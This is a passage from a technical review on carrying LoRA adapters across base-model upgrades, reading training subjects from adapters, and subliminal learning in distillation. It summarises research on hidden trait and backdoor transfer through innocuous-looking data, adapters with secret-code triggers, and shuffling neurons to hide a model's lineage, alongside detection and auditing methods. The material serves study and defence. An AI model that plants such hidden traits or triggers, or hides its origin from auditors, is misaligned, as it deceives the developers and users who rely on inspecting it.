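The output is the same because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. This holds exactly in simple networks. Transformers allow some such changes, but fewer, because several components share the same activations and normalisation can interfere.

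The new model's ancestry affects how serious the mismatch is. A successor that continues training from the old weights starts with the same axes and drifts away from them, while there is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch to share them. A new generation may also have a different structure, so that some of an old adapter's matrices have no matching weights to attach to. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 ordinary attention layers. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, only six of them with ordinary attention, and its vocabulary has grown from about 152,000 to 248,000 tokens.

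A developer has five options, listed here in rough order of cost:

| Option | Data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the module unchanged | None, except for testing | The update changed activations that the module relies on, or the shapes of the matrices |
| Project it into the new model's weight space | None, only both models' weights | The models are not close relatives, or the module is an ordinary LoRA adapter |
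| Learn a small alignment map | Unlabelled text to run through both models | No simple map relates the two sets of activations |
| Use it as a starting point for training | Labelled examples of the task | A better starting point exists for the new model |
| Distil it into a new module | Prompts that cover the task, and a working copy of the old model | The prompts miss part of the task, or the old model is weak at it |

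### Attaching the module unchanged

*ReLoRA* describes a test of an old adapter on successive versions of one base model. The researchers trained an adapter for the MMLU exam on Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the base further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage, they attached the original adapter to the updated base.

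The adapter did worse on all four updated versions than on its original base, but each version still did better with the adapter than without it. The adapter did best on the fourth version, which had been through the most updates. The suggested explanation is that the news text used in the last update resembles the text Llama originally learned from. The kind of update therefore seems to matter more than the number, though the evidence comes from one sequence of updates and one benchmark. The news update may also have reversed some of the earlier drift, and a test with the updates in another order could have shown whether it did.

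Chen and colleagues trained personal adapters for 19 people on Qwen3-4B to predict which of 15 tags each person would give a film, then copied the adapters to a real later release with the same architecture. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and predictions got worse for 18 of the 19 people. A general film-tagging adapter trained for the new release, with no personal data, scored 44.5%, so the copied adapters kept about half of their advantage over a non-personal one. Copying may be acceptable for a few days, but it is a poor permanent solution.

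Copying only the parts of a module that fit the new base model works less well. When Chen and colleagues moved adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, some of the adapter matrices still had the right shape. Attaching just those raised accuracy by 0.3 points over Phi-4-mini with no adapter.

### Projecting it into the new model's weight space

*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduced an adapter designed to transfer to another base model without any data. It uses singular value decomposition to split the base model's weight matrix into pieces σuvᵀ. Training changes only the strengths σ of the largest pieces and keeps the directions u and v fixed. An image-style adapter therefore takes up only 0.16 megabytes, compared with 34 megabytes for a rank-32 LoRA.

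To move the adapter, the developer computes

ΔW_new = UUᵀ ΔW_old VVᵀ

where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions of the new model's matrix. This removes any part of the change that lies outside those directions. It cannot work out which old axis corresponds to which new one. If the new matrix is square and has full rank, and the developer keeps all its directions, the formula returns the old change exactly. In the review example, a permitted module could multiply both of model 1's weights by 1.5, which means adding (1, −0.5). Projection onto model 2's weights turns this into (0.4, −0.8), which lowers the score from 5 to 3 instead of raising it to 7.5.

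The method therefore depends on the two models using similar directions. Farhadzadeh and colleagues measure this similarity first and transfer the adapter only to layers where it is high enough. They tested closely related versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In eight comparisons on two art styles, the transferred adapters scored between 5.3% lower and 3.6% higher on a standard quality measure than adapters trained directly on the new model. The variety of the images fell by up to 13.2%.

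Ordinary LoRA adapters lost more quality in projection than LoRA-X adapters did. The quality score of a rank-32 adapter fell from 0.315 to 0.247, or about 22%. A developer therefore has to choose LoRA-X before training, and can't use it to make an existing library of ordinary adapters transferable. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also estimate that transfer between model families is much harder, and they leave transfer across language-model architectures to future work.

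Other methods match the layers of two models and convert the weights. Chen and colleagues applied one of them, LoRASuite, to the Phi upgrade and got 8.9% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. They had to write their own implementation because the published code did not support these models, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

### Learning a small alignment map

An alignment map translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. To fit one, a developer runs the same texts through both models, records the activations as X_new and X_old, and looks for a matrix T such that

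X_new T ≈ X_old

In the review example, T swaps the two numbers. It turns model 2's (1, 3) into (3, 1), so the stored change (1, 0) again acts on the food, and the score rises to 8.

*GRAFT* uses this method to move adapters from Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, to a relative that also handles images. Fitting the maps took 461 texts (about 65,000 tokens), and the same maps work for every adapter moved between these two models. A developer can multiply T into the LoRA matrix A after training, so the finished adapter runs at normal speed. The matrix B is not corrected, so its output stays in the old model's coordinates. This is probably tolerable for such close relatives but would not be for unrelated models.

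#### Why the map should stay simple

Han argues that an alignment map should have low capacity, so that it can express only simple transformations. A rotation or other linear map can turn, stretch and mix the features a model already has, but it can't carry out a new multi-step computation, as a deep network can. If a developer used a deep network as the map and fitted it on arithmetic problems, the network could learn to solve them itself. The old adapter would appear to have moved successfully, when the developer had unknowingly retrained the skill in the map. The good score wouldn't show whether the two models represent arithmetic in similar ways.

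The argument seems right to me in principle as a warning about what such a score measures, but Han did not test it at scale.

Most of the experiments damaged some layers of a model and then restored them from an intact copy, so the two models shared coordinates from the start. Han says this setup does not test alignment between independently trained models.

GRAFT's maps are simple in that they are linear, but they are also large. Qwen2.5-7B has activations of width 3,584, so one square map has about 12.8 million numbers, and GRAFT's 84 maps have about 1.1 billion, far more than a typical adapter. A developer who wants to check a more flexible map could fit a second one around an adapter filled with random numbers. If that combination does as well as the original, the map itself has learned the skill.

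### Using the old module as a starting point

A developer who has labelled examples can continue training the moved module. GRAFT does this with up to 3,000 examples per task. On ten text tasks, its accuracy averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters that started from random numbers. One task gained 4.6 points and one lost 0.95.

This is weak evidence for the alignment map. The old adapters varied in rank, up to 128, while the new ones all had rank 16, so some of the gain may come from the difference in size. The main comparison also doesn't test starting from the same old adapters without the map. The researchers used one pair of models and one random seed.

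ReLoRA starts training from a mix of the old adapter and a compressed copy of the difference between the old and new base models. To set the strength of each part, it tries 20 pairs of values on 512 labelled examples and keeps the best pair. Training then penalises large departures from this starting point, strongly at first and weakly later. The best strength for the old adapter was always between 1.4 and 1.9, so the adapter needed amplifying after the update.

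ReLoRA's largest speedup was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it reached 91% accuracy 8.9 times sooner than training from scratch. Over six tasks, it cut the total time, including the search for strengths, from 12,628 to 5,437 minutes. Attaching the old adapter and continuing to train achieved most of that saving, taking about 6,670 minutes, and its average accuracy was only 0.7 points lower (89.2% against 89.9%). Developers should probably try this simpler method first.

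The base updates in these timing tests were rank-64 LoRA changes, which are much milder than a new model generation. In Chen and colleagues' test on the real Qwen3-4B update, when they retrained with labels, starting from the old personal adapter gave accuracy 1.0 point lower than starting from the new release's general film-tagging adapter, which is a much better starting point than random weights. An old module is a useful starting point only if nothing better is available for the new base.

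### Distilling it into a new module

Distillation avoids the problem of coordinates because it uses only the old model's outputs. Han's experiments support using outputs. Training a damaged model to match the original's internal activations made the activations almost identical by a standard similarity measure (about 0.99), but the damaged model's perplexity remained 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's. Training it to match the original's outputs brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the original's.

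The difficulty is finding prompts when the training data has gone. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, proposed the following procedure:

1. While the original data is still available, train the adapter and also a *discriminator*, a second small adapter that learns to tell real task prompts from synthetic ones. Keep five examples of the task.
2. When the new base model arrives, show it the five examples and have it write many similar prompts.
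3. Discard the prompts that the discriminator recognises as synthetic.
4. Have the old model and adapter answer the rest, and train a new adapter on the answers.

On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B with its adapters averaged 43.3%. Gemma-7B, from a different family, averaged 37.8% alone and 45.4% with the transferred adapters. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B with its adapters scored 45.9%. Gemma-7B already scored 60.5% alone, and the transfer added only 0.7 points. Each transfer took about ten hours on one GPU.

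The procedure fails if the new model infers the wrong task from five examples, and a developer who didn't train a discriminator in time can't add one later. Lacking one may not matter much. When Chen and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' filter to their film-tagging task, it changed accuracy by 0.0 to 0.6 points.

#### Heirloom: new layers and a new vocabulary

Heirloom distils a personal adapter on the phone, so private data never leaves it. Because the phone may not have enough memory to hold both base models at once, it first runs the old model on the prompts, saves the answers and unloads the model. It then loads the new model and trains an adapter to give the same answers, starting from the vendor's general adapter.

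The old and new models divide text into different tokens, so Heirloom compares their probabilities for the 15 film tags instead of for every possible token. Each model scores the first token of each tag in its own vocabulary, and Heirloom converts each model's scores into 15 probabilities. The saved answers for 128 films take up only 3.8 kilobytes. Matching all 15 probabilities gave 1.8 to 3.3 points more accuracy than copying only the top tag. For tasks with free-text answers, the new model learns from text the old one wrote.

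| Film-tagging accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with the vendor's adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Heirloom, with film descriptions the phone had kept | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom, with descriptions the new model wrote | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
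| Retraining with the user's own tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Heirloom kept accuracy essentially unchanged across all three upgrades. When Chen and colleagues replaced the personal teacher with a non-personal one, accuracy fell to about 43–44%, so the benefit comes from the old personal adapter.

Heirloom worked best with film descriptions that the old adapter had trained on. The old adapter's answers to these often repeat the user's original tags, so Heirloom partly recovers labels that the phone had deleted. Heirloom works less well when the phone keeps only a small part of the history. On a product-rating task with 450 past reviews per user, accuracy was 73.8% before the upgrade. After it, accuracy was 74.5% with all the reviews and 72.9% with only 128. On headline writing, retraining with the user's own headlines was clearly better than using Heirloom.

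For the 4B upgrade, distillation took 38 minutes and used 20% of the phone's battery, while retraining with labels used 5.3%. Without any stored descriptions, distillation would have used an estimated 60–69%. The accuracy figures come from training on ordinary GPUs, but 28 adapters trained on phones gave the same answers as their GPU-trained versions on 891 of 919 test items.

### When to move a module and when to retrain it

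A developer should first test the new base model without any module. If it does better than the old model did with the module, as Gemma-7B did on MMLU, the module may add little.

If the module is still needed and the labelled data is available, retraining is usually the best choice. It gave the highest accuracy in each column of the Heirloom table, and it doesn't copy the old model's mistakes or other traits. After a mild update to the base model, starting from the old adapter can save time, and a short trial will show whether it does.

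Distillation makes more sense when the labels are no longer available but the old model still runs, or when users need the new system to behave like the old one. In the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, Heirloom wrongly answered 14% of the questions the old model had answered correctly, compared with 21% for retraining.

After an update that keeps the architecture, a developer can reasonably attach a module unchanged as a stopgap if they test it on the actual task. Projection and alignment maps are worth trying between closely related models, especially when a library is too large to retrain. Neither approach is as well supported for a new generation with different layers. Developers should therefore keep the old base model until every module has a tested replacement, because a developer who has lost the training data can't distil the modules without it.

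## What a module carries over from its training data and its teacher

Distillation can pass on more than the intended skill. Any module may retain evidence of its training data, which someone who has the module's file may be able to read. It may also retain behaviour inherited from its *teacher*, the model that wrote the training data.

A module can have either trace without the other. An adapter fine-tuned on lists of numbers may hold nothing private and still make its base model favour cats, because the model that generated the numbers favoured cats. An adapter trained on hospital doctors' letters has no teacher model, but anyone who examines it may be able to tell what subject it was trained on.

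### Reading the subject from activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, worked out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 unrelated texts. For an adapter, this means running the base model with the adapter off and then on.
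2. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. Subtract the earlier model's activations from the later model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate the average into words. The logit lens can do this, but a tool called Patchscope gave clearer results. It inserts the difference into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat tokens, and records which token the model predicts next.
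4. Amplify the difference. Add a multiple of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, and make the multiple as large as possible without making the answers incoherent.

The texts have no subject in common, so their individual effects mostly cancel in the average, leaving the shift that fine-tuning causes on every input. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words associated with this shift included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the shift was amplified, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

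Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. GPT-5 received the words and the amplified answers, could ask each pair of models five questions, and then described the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5.

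With the activation differences, GPT-5 identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, but it reached a grade of at least 4, which required specific details, for only 30%. Without the differences, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions, and reached a grade of at least 4 for 1%.

The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the input. Minder and colleagues checked this in three small models by resetting activations along the shifted direction to their values before fine-tuning. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better, while the third was sensitive to any such replacement.

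This explanation suggests mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. With 40,000 fine-tuning texts, adding 4,000 unrelated ones made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 added, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces after the smallest addition, but it also learned the intended false facts less well. Learning suffered less in the other two models.

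Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training on a moderately wide domain left a partial one. Most modules are trained more narrowly, since developers usually make each one for a single job. If a developer publishes an adapter for one kind of contract or one disease, others will probably be able to find out which.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, took a more direct approach and trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model state what it was fine-tuned on. They first made thousands of small adapters with known subjects for one base model. They then trained a single *describing adapter*, A, to minimise

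loss = average of −log P(yᵢ | q, base + adapterᵢ + A)

where q is a fixed question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the right answer for adapter i. The same A has to produce a different answer for each adapter, so it cannot succeed by memorising one. It has to make the model use information from whichever adapter is attached.

In the first test, each adapter made the model refer to a particular subject, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on 100 others. Its answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale. Asking the modified model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The describing adapter also scored about 4.6 when an invisible character replaced the code, although it had never been trained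 on such triggers.

In the second test, each adapter learned from 100 news stories that a language model had written from one headline, with the headline's content spread across each story. The describing adapter reconstructed the headlines behind 100 adapters it had not seen better than someone could by asking the model for a story and summarising it.

A describing adapter trained for one of these tests was essentially useless for the other, so an auditor would need thousands of labelled examples for each base model and each kind of question. All the test adapters had a subject to find, so the scores don't measure how often the method would report a subject that isn't there.

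### Predicting attributes from the weights alone

Both methods run the base model. In *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026), a separate network reads only the adapter's file, which would take much less compute for a hub with thousands of adapters.

Different pairs of LoRA matrices can describe the same adapter, since (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix G. W2T removes this ambiguity by applying the singular value decomposition to BA, which gives the same pieces σuvᵀ for every such pair, apart from conventions about sign and order. To avoid building the full matrix, it factors B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one. It then needs to decompose only the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ, which is 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter. A transformer trained on labelled adapters uses the resulting pieces to predict an adapter's attributes.

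The results for training content are uneven. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random adapter with an attribute above a random one without it (50% for guessing).

| Adapters trained on | Attributes to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Facial features | 89.6% |
| Photographs of birds | Traits of the species | 73.7% |
| Short texts | Emotions | 61.3% |

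The language result is weak, with W2T averaging only 5.67 out of 100 on a stricter measure that combines precision and recall for each emotion. W2T did far better at predicting adapters' scores on a set of school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. In each collection, the test adapters came from the same batch as the training adapters, so none of these figures shows that W2T works on adapters that someone else made with different settings.

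Automatic routers could use a method like W2T to sort adapters that have no description. In a search for adapters trained on the same task, W2T scored 65.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.7 for measuring the angle between the raw weights. For GSM8K adapters, however, measuring the angle worked better.

### What this means for private training data

A common argument for modules is that an organisation can share a module without sharing its training data. These results weaken that argument but don't refute it, because the researchers recovered subjects, headlines and attributes that many training examples had in common. Recovering one patient's record would be a different and probably harder task.

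Even the shared subject of the training data can be sensitive. A law firm's adapter might reveal which merger the firm is working on, much as Goel and colleagues' adapters revealed their headlines. The risk is greater for personal adapters, such as those in Heirloom, because all the training data concerns one person, so anything someone reads from the file is a fact about that person.

Mixing in unrelated text weakens one way of reading the subject but does not guarantee privacy. The owner of sensitive data should probably control access to the module as strictly as access to the data, or use differentially private training, as Shi and colleagues recommended for FlexOlmo.

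### How a student inherits a trait from number lists

Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025. A model fine-tuned on another model's output can acquire a trait that nobody could find by reading the output. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

1. Give the teacher a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
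2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on these lists, without the teacher's system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, with 100 answers to each.

Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and a rank-32 LoRA adapter to raise the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used 100,000 lists and a newer Qwen model. A cat appeared as a loved animal in 42% of their student models' answers, compared with 8% of the original model's. But Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins in Qwen2.5-7B, and none at all in Llama 3.1.

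A preference for a particular animal is convenient to study because it is harmless, but researchers have also transferred misaligned behaviour and attitudes towards political figures. Amjith and colleagues also cite research in which students acquired capabilities and *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The training data can be program code or written reasoning as well as numbers.

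#### Why numbers can carry a preference

To see how this is possible, suppose that two activations, a₁ and a₂, determine how likely the base model is to write each of three tokens. The token "47" has the score 0.5a₁ − a₂, "83" has 0.5a₁ + a₂, and "cat" has a₁ + a₂. The teacher's system prompt raises a₁ by 2, which raises the scores of both numbers by 1 and the score of "cat" by 2.

The only change in the student's training data is that both numbers have become more common. To match this, the student has to raise both scores by 1, and the only shift that does so is raising a₁ by 2. This also raises the score of "cat" by 2, although the word never appears in the data.

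In a different base model, "47" might have the score a₁, "83" the score a₂ and "cat" the score a₁ − a₂. Matching the numbers now means raising both activations by 1, which leaves the score for "cat" unchanged.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that real models behave much like this. The teacher's system prompt has roughly the same effect as adding one vector to its activations, and the student learns a vector that points in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues kept the system prompt but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the preference transferred. Undoing the student's change along its learned vector removed over half of the effect.

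Their account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more an animal's vector changed the base model's answers, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer (correlation 0.752). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the base model's answers, and none of these preferences transferred.

### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

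Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why transfer should work between models with the same starting weights, and found no transfer between models that had started from different ones. A simplified version of the mathematics goes like this. Suppose that the teacher's weights are the base model's weights plus a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same base weights and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

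Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whether it trains on cat stories or random numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K, so the overlap becomes Δ · ηKᵀJΔ, which can be positive or negative.

This argument shows that shared starting weights can be enough for transfer, but not that they are necessary. It also covers only a single small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, while in practice students train for many steps on sampled text.

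In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a teacher and student must share starting weights for subliminal learning to occur. They used small language models without chat training, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo with 1 billion. Some teacher-student pairs differed only in their random starting weights, others only in the order or source of their training text. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained a student on number lists the teacher wrote. Control students trained on lists from a teacher without the preference.

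The table shows how many students gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median increase among those students only, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
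| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition produced far more successful students than chance would, so the effect does not require teacher and student to share starting weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. Sharing them does make the effect much stronger. In Pythia, the median increase was about 44 times larger when teacher and student were the same model than when they differed in both starting weights and data order. Large increases between different models were rare, although the maximum when both differed was 61.1 points.

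The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. An experiment with a few students per condition could easily miss an effect of one or two points that appears in a fifth of runs, while Tang and colleagues did thousands of runs. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after unusually long training, which made the students worse at language, so practical distillation may produce less transfer. The models are also tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how the numbers would change in large ones.

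Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The bear preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs that crossed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This is less surprising than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the tokens being compared sharply reduced transfer within one model. It eliminated almost all of the transfer in a similar test from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the preference had therefore been visible in the probabilities for animal names.

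A developer who distils a module from full probabilities should expect to copy more of the teacher's other tendencies too.

### Other disputed conditions

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. Subliminal learning is a concern for modules either way, because LoRA is the most common format for language-model modules, and Nief and colleagues found strong transfer at commonly used ranks such as 8, 32 and 64.

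Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer requires an *adaptive optimizer*, which scales the step separately for each weight. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent after raising the learning rate considerably, so the earlier failure with plain gradient descent may have come from the settings.

The student's own system prompt strongly affects how often the trait it learned from its teacher appears. Nief and colleagues trained the wolf students with Qwen's default system prompt. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that same prompt, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. In cat and eagle students, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. A tester who uses a different system prompt from the one in training could easily miss the trait.

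### The inherited trait may not be the teacher's

Testing a student only for the teacher's known trait can also miss the teacher's influence. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, each with 30 possible answers, the answer whose probability rose most was not the teacher's trait.

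The teacher's own trait gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with 1 in 30 (3%) if gains were random. In 508 cases, a related answer gained more than the teacher's trait. The student therefore tends to pick up something close to the teacher's trait, but often not the exact trait. In all these experiments, the teacher and student had the same base model.

A teacher's attitude toward something can fail to carry over to its students. Amjith and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. But for the colour crimson, only students of the teacher that loved it often called it their favourite. A developer therefore can't count on a teacher's dislike carrying over to the module.

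A trait can also become visible only when the model is used for something else. Amjith and colleagues put a student model in place of the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. When the student had acquired a preference for cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students that had acquired a favourite colour left the images almost unchanged, although the preference was still detectable in their weights.

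### Why filtering by meaning is not enough

Removing every mention of a trait from the training data does not guarantee that a module is free of it. In the standard experiment, the filter leaves only numbers, and the students still picked up the teacher's trait. Ordinary prose can carry more traces of the teacher than numbers can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

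Scrambling the data does not reliably prevent transfer either. In earlier studies, shuffling numbers across the teacher's lists removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Tang and colleagues instead generated artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo.

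Choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family should reduce the risk in most cases. But upgrades are easiest to manage within one family, where the old and new models share the most.

#### Checking the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts offer a check that a developer can run before training. It uses the fact that a teacher's data fits the teacher's own system prompt best. If s* is the teacher's prompt and s is any other, the expected training loss under s is

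loss(s) = constant + D(s*, s)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs under the two prompts. D is zero when s equals s*, so a perfect search for the prompt with the lowest loss would recover the teacher's instruction.

Searching all possible texts is impossible, so SALVE first trains a *soft prompt*, a list of 128 adjustable vectors that replaces the system prompt, to make the base model predict the data well. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answers are often useless, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it writes 64 candidate continuations, measures how well each predicts 256 of the training examples, and keeps the best four.

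SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The next-best method did so in 7 runs, and the other seven methods in none. SALVE also found the trait in data that had not changed the student, which is useful because the same data might change a student under other training settings. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from an activation vector instead of a prompt.

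#### Checking the module

Someone who has only the adapter can use the *weight lens*, which Amjith and colleagues developed. For each word w in a list, they compute a direction τ_w from the base model's activations for that word. They then measure how strongly the adapter writes in that direction:

score(w) = Σ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW‖², summed over the matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations

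For example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0), "truck" has the direction (0, 1), and the adapter's only weight change has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). The score is 3² + 1² = 10 for "cat" and 0² + 1² = 1 for "truck", so "cat" ranks first.

The right word ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The near misses were "kitten", which ranked first for the cat students, and "turquoise", which ranked first for one teal student. The alternative, which requires no access to the weights, is to rank 30 possible answers by the students' own probabilities. This put the right answer first for at most 17 students.

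Some word always ranks first, even for an adapter without a hidden trait, so the method also needs a way to recognise clean adapters. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's scores with those of ten neutral students, trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. A threshold that detected 90% of the students with traits flagged none of the neutral ones. With only ten neutral students, though, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%. The tests also used only one base model, simple traits and adapters that had learned nothing else of substance. In a medical adapter, words about medicine would presumably rank highest, and a hidden trait might be much further down.

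| Check | What it needs | Misses in tests | What can hide the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The training data and the base model | 2 of 20 runs | A teacher that got its trait from an activation vector |
| Weight lens | The adapter's weights, the base model and neutral adapters for comparison | 6 of 30 not ranked first, none outside the top ten | Possibly the module's legitimate content |
| Activation differences | Running the model with and without the module | Broad subject missed for 3 of 33 models | Unrelated text mixed into the training data |
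| Describing adapter | Thousands of labelled adapters for the same base model | Average score of 4.6–4.8 out of 5 | A kind of change absent from its training |
| Ranking the module's own answers | The module's answer probabilities and reference models | At least 13 of 30 not ranked first | A different system prompt from the one in training |

None of these checks can clear a module on its own, since each finds only the kinds of trait it can express. A developer who made the module should also train a matched control module on answers to the same training prompts from the teacher's base model, without the trait or special prompt. The developer can then compare the two modules under the system prompt used in training and several others, testing for related traits as well as the suspected one. Someone who downloads a module can do this only if they know its teacher. If the manifest doesn't name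 the teacher, they first have to work out the module's lineage.

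## Working out which model a module came from

People usually ask which model a module came from because of a problem with an earlier model in its lineage. A company may discover that a base model's licence restricts commercial use and need to know which of its products contain that model. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, everyone who runs a model derived from it needs a warning. An ordinary defect in a base model can also cause faults in dozens of derived models, whose developers may each be looking for the cause separately.

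Published documentation often doesn't name a model's parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), from the Model Atlas project, reports that over 60% of models on the Hugging Face Hub have no documentation at all and under 30% name a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a lineage-testing tool, uses the project's "over 60%" figure for models that document no parent, but the true share is probably above 70%.

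Even a model card that mentions a parent may name the wrong one. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an analysis of over 800,000 models, found that cards often name the family's original base model instead of the immediate parent. Someone tracing a recall could then miss a fault that a developer introduced in an intermediate model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that cards also get shorter from parent to child, with the parent's card about twice as long on average.

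### Testing whether two models are related

One test is to compare two models' weights using cosine similarity, which is usually high between a fine-tuned model and its parent because fine-tuning leaves most of the weights much the same. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the neurons inside a layer and reorder the connecting weights to match, which leaves every output unchanged. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, did this to fine-tuned versions of four public language models, and the cosine test lost over 93% of its signal each time.

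Their own test survives the shuffle because it multiplies the matrices together first. A feed-forward block in a transformer expands the activations with one matrix, W_in, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result with another matrix, W_out, and adds it to the block's input. Leaving out the non-linear function, the two matrices combine into

M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the neurons with a permutation matrix P turns the product M = W_out W_in into W_out PᵀP W_in. This still equals M because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

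Training tends to build up the diagonal of M in any network whose blocks add their output to their input, so this pattern is not evidence that two networks are related. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry and call the result the *centred residual signature*.

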